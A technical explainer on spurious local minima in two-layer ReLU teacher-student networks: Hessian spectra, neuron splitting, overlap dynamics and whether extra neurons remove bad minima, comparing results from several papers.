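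Because training stops near a minimum rather than exactly at it, the eigenvalues no longer repeat exactly. When Arjevani and Field added random noise to the weights of a spurious minimum at k = 20, the eigenvalues spread into clusters around the exact values.

### Good and bad minima side by side

The same table describes both types of spurious minima, where the eigenvalues differ from those at the global minimum only by terms of order 1/√d and have the same multiplicities. Arjevani and Field also listed numerical spectra for particular sizes, which show how close the match is at d = 100.

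| | Global minimum | One neuron reversed | All neurons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | about 0.003 | about 0.14 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.091 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Lower large group | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| Upper large group | 0.409 | 0.406 | 0.380 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 25.8 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

All the eigenvalues are positive in all three columns, so the second-order test classifies each point as a strict local minimum. The eigenvalues' sizes also do little to distinguish the minima. When all the neurons are reversed instead of one, the loss is about fifty times higher, but the largest eigenvalue is almost the same and the upper group shifts by about 6%. In a network with d = 10,000, the smallest eigenvalue at the all-reversed minimum would be only about 0.003 below the global minimum's, even though the loss would be close to 0.18.

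The match is much worse in small networks, because 1/√d shrinks slowly. At d = 10 the smallest eigenvalue is still 0.091 at the global minimum, but 0.032 with one neuron reversed and 0.017 with all reversed.

### How a saddle becomes a minimum as d grows

In still smaller networks, the gap is large enough to change the sign of the smallest eigenvalue. For the family with one neuron reversed, it takes these values:

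| d | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | −0.0077 | 0.0047 | 0.0141 | 0.0320 | 0.0551 | 0.0782 |

The value at d = 6 agrees with Safran and Shamir's certified bound. At d = 5 the same arrangement of neurons is still a critical point, but a strict saddle. Because of the symmetry, the smallest eigenvalue has multiplicity d − 2, so the saddle has three independent descent directions, which all disappear together as d grows. Consistent with this, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima with fewer than six neurons.

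The equations make sense even for a fractional number of inputs d, so Arjevani and Field could locate the change between 5 and 6, at d ≈ 5.71. This shows that the change is continuous, with an eigenvalue passing through zero while the critical point persists.

The type I families also change from saddles to minima as d grows. With all neurons reversed, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.0058 at d = 5 and 0.0015 at d = 6. With all but one reversed, the listed values are negative at d = 6 and positive at d = 7. Arjevani and Field's preliminary experiments suggested that adding student neurons while keeping d fixed turns the minima back into saddles.

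### Hidden minima

Gradient descent reaches the two types at very different rates, although their spectra are so similar. Starting from Xavier initialisation, it often ends at type II minima. Arjevani reports that standard gradient-based methods never find the type I minima, and calls them hidden for that reason, though Arjevani and Field had earlier written that stochastic gradient descent finds the all-reversed family only rarely. Safran and Shamir's results also suggest that training rarely or never reaches type I minima, because the average loss at their spurious minima was at most 0.033, whereas a type I minimum at d = 20 has a loss of roughly 0.1.

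The starting loss does not explain this. Runs do not start below the hidden minima, because the expected loss at initialisation is at least ten times the loss at either type of minimum. The leading terms of the spectrum cannot explain it either, because they are identical for both types.

Arjevani therefore computed the next terms, of order 1/√d. They lower the smallest eigenvalue from ¼ − 1/(2π) by about 0.32/√d at type I minima and by about 0.10/√d at type II minima with one neuron reversed. They also determine which eigenvectors have the smallest eigenvalue, which affects the shape of the loss around the minimum.

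We can describe that shape by finding the point of lowest loss on a sphere of radius r around the minimum. As r grows from zero, these points trace out a curve. This curve is an example of what Arjevani calls a tangency arc, along which the spheres are tangent to the surfaces of constant loss. Arjevani proved that the curve of lowest loss leaves the minimum in the direction of an eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

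At type I minima, that eigenvector belongs to the group of cyclic tilts described above, and even the most symmetric member of this group treats two neurons differently from the rest. At a type II minimum with one neuron reversed, the eigenvector belongs to another group, whose most symmetric members treat only one more neuron differently. The easiest way out of a hidden minimum therefore breaks more of its symmetry. At the global minimum, both groups have the same eigenvalue, 0.091, so neither direction is favoured.

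Arjevani also followed such arcs numerically, in steps of about 0.001, until they reached another critical point or a fork. The length of the shortest arc estimates how isolated a minimum is. At d = 7, the shortest arcs from the three spurious families had lengths of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.62, against 1.16 for the global minimum. For scale, a teacher neuron has length one. At d = 100, all four lengths were between 0.97 and 1.03, so this difference also fades as the network grows.

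The arcs distinguish type I minima from type II minima, which the leading eigenvalues cannot do. But type II includes both spurious and global minima, so knowing the type is not enough to tell whether a minimum is good. It is also unproven that the extra symmetry breaking is what keeps training away from type I. That symmetry breaking is a difference close to the minimum, while the path of a training run depends on the loss much further out.

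### What this means for flatness and generalisation

A long-standing hypothesis is that flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly, generalise better, meaning the network makes smaller errors on inputs outside its training data. Researchers often measure flatness by the Hessian's eigenvalues. Here the loss is a population loss, so it measures generalisation directly. The global minimum generalises perfectly and the all-reversed minimum badly, yet their eigenvalues get closer as d grows. Arjevani and Field concluded that no notion of flatness based only on the Hessian's eigenvalues can separate global from spurious minima in this setting.

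Where the eigenvalues do differ, choosing the flatter minimum would mean choosing the wrong one. At d = 100, the sum of the eigenvalues, a common measure of sharpness, is 5,000 at the global minimum, about 4,970 with one neuron reversed and about 4,710 with all reversed. The smallest eigenvalue gives the same order, so the worst of these minima is the flattest by both measures.

Arjevani and Field point out, however, that other measures of a basin's width may still work. More importantly, this setting cannot test the usual form of the hypothesis, in which flatness helps to choose among minima that fit a finite training set equally well but make different errors on new inputs. The minima compared here have different losses, so the loss alone would identify the good one, and two minima with the same population loss generalise equally well. The result is still a counterexample to the stronger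 claim that flatness by itself is a sign of a good minimum.

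## Why does adding a neuron create a negative eigenvalue at a spurious minimum?

Adding a neuron lets two student neurons together reproduce one old neuron and then tilt in opposite directions. Their tilts cancel on nearly all inputs. The ½I term in the Hessian, which makes the loss rise when a single neuron moves, also cancels. The remaining curvature is zero at a global minimum, but some of it is negative at every spurious minimum that Safran, Yehudai and Shamir tested.

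### Splitting one neuron into two

Neuron splitting adds a neuron to a student network at a local minimum by replacing one of its n neurons, w, with two neurons, aw and (1 − a)w, where a is between 0 and 1. Both are active on exactly the inputs where w was active, and their outputs add up to the output of w. The student's output is therefore unchanged on every input, so the loss stays the same.

The gradient also stays at zero. For any neuron, it is the average of the student's error times the input x, counting only the inputs on which the neuron is active. Splitting a neuron changes neither the error nor which inputs activate it, so the split point is a critical point of the network with n + 1 neurons for every a. These points form a line of constant loss.

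The second derivatives do change. Write the diagonal Hessian block of w as ½I + H′, where H′ is the student h₁ terms minus the teacher ones. Since h₁ is inversely proportional to the neuron's length, H′ becomes H′/a for the first new neuron and H′/(1 − a) for the second. The angle between the new neurons is zero, so they add no h₁ term for each other, and the block that links them, given by the mixed derivative h₂, is ½I. Their diagonal blocks are therefore ½I + H′/a and ½I + H′/(1 − a).

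Now move the first neuron in the direction u and the second in the direction −u, with u of length one. The curvature of the loss along this joint movement is

uᵀ(½I + H′/a)u − 2uᵀ(½I)u + uᵀ(½I + H′/(1 − a))u = uᵀH′u / (a(1 − a)).

The ½I terms contribute ½ − 1 + ½ = 0. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, taking u to be a corresponding eigenvector makes the curvature negative for every a. Safran and colleagues used this to show that the split point is a strict saddle, even when the point before splitting was a strict local minimum. For a single neuron, a negative eigenvalue of H′ does not guarantee negative curvature, because moving the neuron always adds the ½ term.

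The joint movement has length √2, so the curvature per unit length is half the value above. This curvature is smallest in magnitude for an equal split, where it equals 2uᵀH′u.

Safran and colleagues define their loss without the factor ½, although their Hessian formulas, like the ones here, include it.

### What H′ measures

We can also see where the negative curvature comes from in the student's output. If we shift the two neurons by tu and −tu for a small t, their total output stays the same on most inputs, because both neurons are active or both are inactive. The exceptions are inputs close to the boundary w·x = 0, where the old neuron switched on. On these inputs, only one of the two neurons is active, and their total output is higher than w's was.

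For a fixed value of u·x, the extra output plotted against w·x is a triangle. Its height is t|u·x| and its base is t|u·x|/(a(1 − a)), so its area is ½t²(u·x)²/(a(1 − a)). Separating the two split neurons therefore adds a thin ridge of positive output along the boundary.

Whether the ridge helps depends on the student's error there, meaning the student's output minus the teacher's. Averaging the error times the ridge over all inputs gives the t² term of the change in loss, and comparing it with the formula above gives

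uᵀH′u = E[error · (u·x)² | w·x = 0] / (√(2π) ‖w‖).

So H′ has a negative eigenvalue if, for some direction u, the student's output along the boundary is too low on a weighted average. The ridge then raises the output there, and the loss falls.

At a global minimum the error is zero on every input, so H′ is zero and every split is another global minimum. H′ therefore distinguishes global minima from these spurious ones, although the eigenvalues of the full Hessian barely differ between the two in large networks.

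The ridge also adds half the average of its square to the loss. Because its height and width are both proportional to t, this term grows like t³, so it doesn't affect the Hessian, but it limits how far the loss falls.

### Splitting the reversed neuron at k = 6

At the spurious minimum with six student and six teacher neurons, the student neuron w₁ points away from its teacher neuron v₁. On the boundary where w₁ switches on, the student's output averages about 2.07 and the teacher's about 2.17, so the student's output is too low there on average.

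Let u = (e₂ − e₃)/√2, which tilts the neuron towards v₂ and away from v₃. This direction is perpendicular to w₁, so the formula for h₁ gives

uᵀh₁(w₁, v)u = ‖v‖ sin θ (1 + (p·u)²) / (2π‖w₁‖).

This sums to 1.265 over the other five student neurons and 1.315 over the six teacher neurons. The difference, uᵀH′u, is −0.050, so an equal split has a curvature of −0.100 per unit length along this direction.

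For an equal split, this joint movement is an exact eigenvector of the new Hessian because the two halves' effects on every other neuron's gradient cancel. Twice each eigenvalue of H′ is therefore an eigenvalue of the new Hessian.

| Tilt of w₁ | Number of directions | Eigenvalue of H′ | Eigenvalue after an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards some of v₂ to v₆ and away from others | 4 | −0.050 | −0.100 |
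| Towards v₁ or away from it | 1 | −0.090 | −0.181 |
| None (only the length changes) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new network has 42 weights, so its Hessian has 42 eigenvalues. The other 36 eigenvalues belong to directions in which the two halves move together, and they stay positive because all the eigenvalues were positive before the split. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to changing a, which moves length from one half to the other.

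Even with a negative eigenvalue, the loss may fall only slightly along a straight line. If the halves move by 0.06 each along u and −u, the loss drops from 0.0251 by only about 0.00014. By 0.1, the cubic increase in loss from the ridge has cancelled nearly all of the decrease. Gradient descent can leave the straight line, but it starts slowly. With a step size of 0.1, a displacement along the steepest of these directions grows by 1.8% per step and takes about 600 steps to go from a millionth to 0.05.

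### Which spurious minima have a neuron that works?

Theorem 9 of Safran and colleagues applies the calculation to every spurious minimum at which no student neuron is zero, whatever the number of neurons. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue for some neuron, splitting that neuron gives a saddle for every a strictly between 0 and 1. If a is 0 or 1, one of the new neurons is zero and the Hessian does not exist. The point is still not a local minimum, because moving a slightly into the interval gives a nearby saddle with the same loss, and there are points of lower loss arbitrarily close to that saddle.

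By Theorem 8, at least one such neuron exists if n is at most k and the lengths of the student neurons add up to at most k. A ReLU neuron with weights w has an average output of ‖w‖/√(2π) on Gaussian inputs, so the second condition means that the student's average output is no higher than the teacher's.

The proof averages uᵀH′u over all directions u. For student neuron i, the average is

(Σ ‖wⱼ‖ sin θ − Σ sin θ) / (2π‖wᵢ‖),

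where the first sum runs over the other student neurons and the second over the k teacher neurons, with θ the angle to wᵢ in each term. If the average is negative, at least one direction must have negative curvature.

If wᵢ is a student neuron at least as long as the average one, the other student neurons have a total length of at most k − k/n, which is at most k − 1 because n ≤ k. The sines in the first sum are at most 1, so that sum is also at most k − 1. In the second sum, each sine is at least its own square. The teacher neurons are perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared cosines of their angles to wᵢ add up to at most 1, and the squared sines add up to at least k − 1. The average is therefore never positive. Safran and colleagues then rule out an average of exactly zero, which would require n = k and student neurons that all have length one.

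The six-neuron minimum narrowly meets the condition, since its neuron lengths add up to 5.976 and the limit is 6. The proof covers the five neurons that nearly match their teacher neurons, because each is 1.039 long and the average length is 0.996. For any of these, the first sum is 4.94 and the second is 5.26, so k − 1 = 5 lies between them. The general argument fails for the reversed neuron, which is only 0.78 long, because the total length of the others is 5.19, above 5. Its H′ still has negative eigenvalues, as the table above shows, because its second sum is 5.43.

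Safran and colleagues could not prove that every spurious minimum meets the condition on the lengths, but they proved a weaker bound of kn, which is 36 in the example. When all the student neurons scale by a common factor, the loss is a quadratic function of that factor. A minimum must lie at the bottom of this parabola, which limits how long the neurons can be.

They therefore tested the condition numerically. For every n = k from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from Xavier initialisation, with a step size of 5/k, until the gradient was no larger than 10⁻¹². They started another 100 runs per size from neurons whose lengths added up to about 2k², twice the largest total that the weaker bound allows at a minimum. At each minimum they found, they checked that all the Hessian's eigenvalues were positive.

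Every minimum met the condition, usually with a total length just below k. H′ also had a negative eigenvalue for every neuron at every spurious minimum, so splitting any neuron at any of these minima gives a saddle.

This is strong evidence about the minima that gradient descent reaches. But the computations used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and they provide little evidence about minima that training never finds, such as the hidden type I minima. Both theorems also cover only the split copies of a narrower network's minima, and a wider network can have other spurious minima.

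### Splitting neurons in other networks

The idea of splitting a neuron predates this setting. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved that each critical point of a network with one hidden layer produces lines of critical points in a network with one more hidden neuron. Such a line can contain local minima as well as saddles. They argued that these lines can cause plateaus, long stretches of training in which the loss barely falls.

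Later work studied embedding, which means placing a narrow network inside a wider one without changing its output. For ReLU networks, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* that whether a minimum stays a minimum depends on how the extra neurons are added. If the added neurons are inactive, it remains a minimum, and the loss is flat in all of their weights. If the wider network contains several copies of an existing neuron, the minimum can become a saddle.

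Adding an inactive neuron does not preserve a spurious minimum in the teacher-student setting. With a finite dataset, a neuron can be inactive on every example and stay inactive after a small change in its weights. With Gaussian inputs, however, every neuron with nonzero weights is active on half of all inputs. Only a neuron with zero weights is inactive, and any change to its weights makes it active.

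*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) identifies which split points are minima for networks with smooth activation functions and a finite dataset. Each neuron in these networks has an adjustable output weight. The split neurons keep the original neuron's input weights and divide its output weight into shares that add up to 1, some of which may be negative.

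Their criterion uses what they call the inner Hessian, which is one of two parts of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to one neuron's input weights. It multiplies the error on each example by the second derivatives of the network's output. The other part comes from the output's first derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues, like the ½I here. H′ is the matrix corresponding to the inner Hessian for ReLU neurons, whose second derivative is zero except at the boundary where they switch on.

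For a split local minimum with positive loss, the results are as follows.

| Eigenvalues of the inner Hessian | The split point is a local minimum if |
|---|---|
| All positive | every share is positive |
| All negative | exactly one share is positive and all the others are negative |
| Some positive, some negative | never |

In every other case in the table, the split point is a saddle. Ding and colleagues also proved that splitting a neuron at a saddle always gives another saddle.

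These theorems require smooth activation functions, so they do not apply directly to ReLU networks, but the pattern is the same. The shares a and 1 − a are both positive, so a negative eigenvalue gives a saddle, as in Theorem 9. The table also shows that splitting a neuron does not always remove a spurious minimum, because the minimum remains if the inner Hessian has only positive eigenvalues and the shares are positive. Safran and colleagues found no such case in their runs with perpendicular teacher neurons.

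### A second proof that uses symmetry

Splitting a neuron produces a special point in the wider network, where two neurons are exactly parallel. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, call this way of adding a neuron "contrived". They instead followed families of symmetric critical points as the student grew from n = k to n = k + 2 neurons, with as many inputs as teacher neurons (d = k). As neurons are added, the split copies remain as lines of critical points, but new isolated critical points also appear, with the same symmetry and nearly the same loss.

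For large d, the new critical points are as follows.

| Family | n = k | n = k + 1 | n = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons reversed | minimum | saddle | no such family |
| One neuron reversed | minimum | minimum | saddle |
| All but one reversed | minimum | minimum | saddle |

The family of minima with all neurons reversed has the full symmetry of the teacher, and one extra neuron is enough to turn these minima into saddles. The other two families have less symmetry because one neuron differs from the rest, and turning them into saddles takes two extra neurons.

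Arjevani and Field showed that a critical point at n = k + 2 is a saddle using only the 2d × 2d block of the Hessian that belongs to the last two student neurons. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never above the smallest eigenvalue of a block formed from the same rows and columns. This holds because the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the lowest curvature over all directions, and the block covers only the directions that move these two neurons. Safran and colleagues' argument with u and −u applies the same principle to a smaller set of directions.

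Symmetry then reduces the problem to a 2 × 2 matrix. A tilt here is a change in a neuron's weights towards some of the d − 1 interchangeable inputs and away from others, with the changes adding up to zero. If the two neurons move by multiples of the same tilt, this part of the Hessian maps the move to another pair of multiples of that tilt, so only the two multiples matter. For large d, the matrix's eigenvalues are about 0.806 and −0.120. There are d − 2 independent tilts, so the saddle has at least d − 2 descent directions. In the six-neuron example, u = (e₂ − e₃)/√2 is one such tilt.

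When all neurons are reversed, adding one neuron creates d − 1 descent directions, again made up of changes that sum to zero. Their eigenvalue tends to ¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π), or about −0.0075, as d grows. Because this value is small and the calculation omits terms of order 1/√d, the calculation by itself determines the sign only when d is large.

With one neuron reversed and one extra neuron, the point is still a minimum, but its smallest eigenvalue tends to only 0.0044, compared with 0.091 at exact width. The smallest eigenvalues of Safran and Shamir's certified minima at n = k + 1 are also close to zero. Arjevani and Field report that points in this family are minima only for d ≥ 8, compared with d ≥ 6 at exact width.

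These minima don't contradict Safran and colleagues' theorems, because they are not split copies. In the certified minimum with eight teacher and nine student neurons, two student neurons point away from the same teacher neuron. They look like the halves of a reversed neuron that split and then moved apart, with one half turning towards the teacher neuron and the other away from it. At k = 6, moving the halves apart in this way is the direction with the most negative eigenvalue.

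So gradient descent that leaves a split saddle may still stop at a nearby minimum that is hardly better. For large d, the loss with one reversed neuron is about 0.297/d at exact width and about 0.267/d with one extra neuron, so the extra neuron lowers it by only a tenth. A second extra neuron lowers it by less than a thousandth more, but turns the point into a saddle. (Arjevani and Field's printed decimals are ten times larger, which conflicts with their own exact value of ½ − 2/π² for the first.)

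The Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any of these critical points, so a small change in the teacher neurons moves each point slightly without changing the number of negative eigenvalues. The results therefore do not require a perfectly symmetric teacher.

These results depend on the family of minima. Arjevani and Field warn that minima with more than one reversed neuron appear for larger d, and that adding two neurons may not be enough to remove them.

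## Do spurious minima survive when the network is wider than it needs to be?

Spurious minima do survive in wider networks, although training reaches them less often. With 17 teacher neurons, Huang and colleagues found that about 87% of random starts miss the global minimum if the student also has 17 neurons, about 40% if it has 18, and well under 1% if it has 19. For one teacher with only three neurons, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that spurious minima exist at every student width of three or more.

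### What splitting leaves open

Splitting a neuron turns each minimum of the narrower network into a line of points in the wider network where two neurons are parallel. These points are saddles because the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. But at most settings of the wider network's weights, no two neurons are parallel. The splitting theorems cover only split copies of points in the narrower network, so they don't determine whether any of these other points are minima. Safran and Shamir certified a minimum with no parallel neurons for eight teacher and nine student neurons.

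A short calculation rules out one other possibility, a spurious minimum that leaves a neuron unused. Let the error be the student's output minus the teacher's, and for a unit vector u let

g(u) = E[error · ReLU(u·x)].

Adding a neuron of length ℓ in direction u changes the loss by ℓ g(u) + ℓ²/4, so a short new neuron lowers the loss whenever g(u) is negative. At a critical point, g is zero in the direction of every student neuron. A formula from Zimmermann and colleagues then reduces the loss to

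L = −½ Σⱼ g(vⱼ).

If the loss is positive, a student neuron with zero weights can lower it by growing in the direction of at least one teacher neuron. A spurious minimum in a wide network therefore has no student neurons with zero weights. Zimmermann and colleagues proved a version of this for three or more input dimensions that also allows negative output weights.

### Describing a network by its overlaps

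Huang and colleagues searched for the new minima directly. They replaced the weights with two tables of overlaps (inner products), Q for those among student neurons, wᵢ·wⱼ, and R for those between student and teacher neurons, wᵢ·vⱼ. The loss depends on the weights only through Q and R, because the ReLU inputs wᵢ·x and vⱼ·x are jointly Gaussian and the overlaps are their variances and covariances. For n = k = 17, R has 289 entries and Q has 153 distinct entries, whatever the input dimension. With 784 inputs, the same student has 13,328 weights.

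The overlaps also follow their own equations during training. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each weight vector moves against its gradient. Taking the inner product of that motion with vⱼ gives

dRᵢⱼ/dt = Σₗ I(wᵢ, vⱼ, vₗ) − Σₗ I(wᵢ, vⱼ, wₗ),

where the first sum runs over teacher neurons and the second over student neurons. I(a, b, c) is the average of (b·x) ReLU(c·x) over inputs, counting only those with a·x > 0. With θ for the angle between a and c, it equals

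((π − θ) b·c + sin θ (‖c‖/‖a‖) a·b) / 2π.

Q has a similar equation. Only overlaps appear on the right-hand sides, so we can solve the equations without knowing the weights.

All these rates of change are zero at any critical point of the loss, whether a minimum or a saddle. They are zero only at critical points, because if the overlaps stay constant, so does the loss, and gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the gradient must be zero. Solving these fixed-point equations therefore finds saddles as well as minima. To tell them apart, Huang and colleagues checked whether training returned to a point after a small random change in the weights.

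### Families of minima with several reversed neurons

With 442 unknowns the equations are still hard to solve, so Huang and colleagues first looked at where training ended. They solved the equations of motion from 10,000 random starts at n = k = 17. The final losses clustered tightly around a few values, and each value matched a particular number of reversed neurons.

Within each cluster, the student neurons fell into two groups, reversed and aligned. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that all neurons in a group have the same overlaps, which leaves eleven unknowns for any network of exact width, or nine if only one neuron is reversed. At the six-neuron minimum, the five in R are −0.60, 0.22, 0.31, 0.99 and −0.05. The four in Q are the squared lengths, 0.61 and 1.08, and the inner products between different student neurons, −0.01 and 0.003. Solving the reduced equations by Newton's method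 gave losses that matched those of the clusters.

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that at any local minimum with non-negative output weights, every student neuron that contributes to the output lies in the span of the teacher neurons. If the teacher neurons are perpendicular and have length one, then Q = RRᵀ, so the unknowns in Q are redundant once R is known. For the reversed neuron above, the squared length is 0.6015² + 5 × 0.2245² ≈ 0.61.

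The families rank by loss according to how many neurons are reversed. With each reversed neuron, the aligned ones lean further to make up the missing slope, and Huang and colleagues argue that the arrangement becomes unstable once they lean too far. This argument must be incomplete, because Arjevani and Field proved that minima with all neurons reversed exist, although training rarely or never finds them.

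Experiments with other activation functions support the idea that the aligned neurons hold the reversed ones in place. A leaky ReLU, which returns 0.01z for negative z, also produced reversed neurons at n = k = 12. The error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, produced none in a few runs. This fits the explanation for ReLU, where a reversed neuron still gets the ½|z| part right and has the wrong sign only on the ½z part. The error function changes sign when z does, so a reversed neuron's output would have the wrong sign for every nonzero z.

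Huang and colleagues also tried forcing the student neurons to stay perpendicular and keep a fixed length. The families disappeared, but training also failed, with final losses mostly between 0.18 and 0.30. They attribute the disappearance to the aligned neurons being unable to change length. But when they fixed only the lengths, the families remained, and 14% of runs at n = k = 17 reached the global minimum, about the same as in ordinary training. The freedom to depart from perpendicular therefore seems to matter more than the freedom to change length.

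The same minima should trap stochastic gradient descent. If it uses each sample once and its step size shrinks to zero as the input dimension grows, its overlaps follow the same equations as gradient flow.

### What one or two extra neurons change

The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended for a teacher with 17 neurons.

| Reversed neurons | n = 17 | n = 18 | n = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
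| One | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Two | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Three | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

At exact width, the trapped runs in the listed families have about two reversed neurons on average. This helps explain why the average loss at Safran and Shamir's spurious minima rises from 0.020 at k = 9 to 0.033 at k = 20, even though each family's loss falls as the network grows.

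With one extra neuron, almost no runs end in the families of minima with one or two reversed neurons, but slightly more runs than before end in the family with four. The 18.79% of runs not listed at n = 18 must include some with five or six reversed neurons, because Huang and colleagues show examples of such minima. Some runs had probably not reached a minimum, since 5.62% had not in another set of runs at this size.

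The extra neuron in the surviving minima has nonzero weights and its own overlaps with the reversed and aligned neurons, so these minima are not copies of the old ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that a configuration with a single reversed neuron is no longer a minimum when the student has one extra neuron, because no run ended there and their solver found no stable solution.

That conclusion is too strong. The certified minimum with eight teacher and nine student neurons has this pattern, with seven aligned neurons, one reversed neuron and one extra neuron. Arjevani and Field also found that this family consists of minima for every d ≥ 8. More likely, the family still exists at k = 17, but its basin of attraction is too small for 10,000 runs to find it. Newton's method could also miss these minima because it finds only solutions near its starting guess.

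Safran and Shamir's averages at n = k + 1 suggest that trapped runs start ending mostly in the other families of minima at about k = 13. From k = 12 to k = 13, the average loss of the trapped runs rises from 0.016 to 0.038 and the average smallest eigenvalue falls from 0.0054 to 0.0015. Only a few runs were trapped at these sizes, but we'd expect these changes if training had switched from minima with one reversed neuron to minima with more.

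### Why the counts disagree

Huang and colleagues report three times what share of runs reached the global minimum, and the figures differ. Safran and Shamir provide a fourth set of counts, from 1,000 runs per network size.

| Source, for k = 17 | n = 17 | n = 18 | n = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, sorted by family | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| Huang and colleagues, comparison of optimisers | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
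| Huang and colleagues, counts by network size | 13.18% | 57.50% | not listed |
| Safran and Shamir | about 10% | about 77% | 100% |

The three figures at n = 17 differ by no more than chance would explain. The differences at n = 18 are too large to be chance, because with 10,000 runs the standard error of a share near 60% is only half a percentage point. So the runs must have differed in some other way, such as how long they lasted or how low the loss had to be to count as a success.

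The largest gap is at n = 19, and the counts by network size do not explain it because they stop at one extra neuron. The higher success rate is more believable. If 22.5% of runs were trapped, Safran and Shamir should have seen about 225 cases in their 1,000 runs, but they saw none. When Huang and colleagues also trained the output weights, 99.48% of runs succeeded. Even the higher rate implies three or four trapped runs per thousand, which would give Safran and Shamir only about a one in 40 chance of seeing none. Differences in the starting weights might explain why they saw none.

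The starting weights could also matter at n = 18, where Safran and Shamir had far fewer trapped runs. They used Xavier initialisation, with as many inputs as teacher neurons. Huang and colleagues drew standard Gaussian weights but divided each neuron's input by √d. Both methods give neurons a length of about one, so the starting lengths don't explain the difference. The starting angles could differ, because random vectors in higher dimensions are closer to perpendicular.

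In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the share of runs trapped with one extra neuron (n = k + 1) rises steadily with the number of teacher neurons k, from 0.07% at k = 8 to 1.93% at k = 10, 13.50% at k = 14 and 51.46% at k = 19. They write that nearly all runs succeed with one extra neuron, but their own success rates for k = 17 are all below 68%. The trapped runs include 75 at k = 9 and n = 10, where Safran and Shamir found none. If the trapped share keeps rising with k, a fixed number of extra neurons won't be enough for all k.

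### Are the surviving minima connected?

Huang and colleagues also asked whether copies of a minimum that differ only in the order of the neurons are isolated from each other. They used the string method, which lays a chain of points between two solutions and moves the chain downhill while keeping its points apart. At exact width, the chain between two global minima crossed barriers of higher loss. With one extra neuron, it stayed at zero loss.

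We can see why by building such a path. Suppose the student matches the teacher and has one spare neuron. The spare neuron can gradually take over v₁ from w₁, growing along v₁ while w₁ shrinks. Once w₁ reaches zero, it becomes the spare neuron and can take over v₂ in the same way. Repeating these steps reaches every order of the neurons while the loss stays at zero.

Huang and colleagues also report flat paths between copies of the surviving spurious minima, and conclude that these minima have merged into continuous families. That conflicts with Safran and Shamir's certificates. At k = 17 and n = 18, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at their minima averages 0.007, so each is a strict minimum and no path of constant loss can leave it. The two findings may be compatible if the paths are only nearly flat. Moving 0.1 from such a minimum along its flattest direction raises the loss by only about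 0.00004, compared with a loss of about 0.03 at the minimum, so a low barrier would be easy to miss.

### A teacher whose spurious minima survive at every width

When the teacher neurons are perpendicular, experiments suggest that a few extra neurons remove most spurious minima that training can reach. But Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher for which some remain however many neurons are added. This teacher is the two-input example they verified in Lean, with three neurons of length one at 0°, 150° and 240°.

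When the student has as many neurons as the teacher, its certified spurious minimum resembles those for teachers with perpendicular neurons. One student neuron, at 65°, points almost directly away from the teacher neuron at 240°. The other two are each rotated about 40° from their teacher neurons towards 240°. The loss is about 0.0042, and the error in the linear part accounts for only 0.0001 of it.

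The effect of splitting one of these neurons depends on the signs of the eigenvalues of H′, the part of the neuron's Hessian block that remains when its two halves move in opposite directions. With two inputs, H′ has one eigenvalue for changing the length of the neuron's weight vector, which is zero, and one for turning it. The table gives the eigenvalue for turning, computed from the weights that Zimmermann and colleagues published.

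| Student neuron | Length | Eigenvalue of H′ | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, at 320° | 1.000 | −0.048 | saddle |
| w₂, at 190° | 1.391 | −0.073 | saddle |
| w₃, at 65° | 0.604 | 0.057 | minimum |

The reversed neuron, w₃, is the exception. The student's output is already too high on average along the boundary where w₃ switches on, and separating the neuron's halves adds output there, which increases the error. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that we can split w₃ into any number of parallel neurons and still have a local minimum. A student with n neurons therefore has a spurious minimum in which n − 2 of them share the direction of w₃.

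The second-order test cannot prove this on its own, because moving length from one copy to another leaves the loss unchanged and gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue. The proof instead compares any nearby student with the three-neuron student we get by merging the copies into one neuron. The merged neuron has their total length and points along their average angle, weighted by length. Splitting it back into copies with lengths ℓⱼ and angles φⱼ changes the loss by

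½ E[(difference in output)²] + Σⱼ ℓⱼ g(φⱼ) − ℓ g(φ̄),

where ℓ is the total length, φ̄ is the average angle and g belongs to the merged student. The first term is never negative. The remaining terms are not negative either, by Jensen's inequality, because a positive eigenvalue of H′ makes g curve upwards near the direction of w₃. The merged student is close to the original minimum, so its loss is no lower than the loss there, and the same must be true of the student with the copies.

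This is consistent with the splitting theorems of Safran, Yehudai and Shamir. One guarantees that at least one neuron has an H′ with a negative eigenvalue. Its proof assumes perpendicular teacher neurons of length one, which is impossible for three neurons in a plane, but its conclusion still holds here for w₁ and w₂. The other theorem shows that splitting such a neuron gives a saddle, which also happens here. Neither theorem implies that every neuron gives a saddle when split. In their experiments with perpendicular teachers, however, every neuron at every spurious minimum had an H′ with a negative eigenvalue, so none was like w₃.

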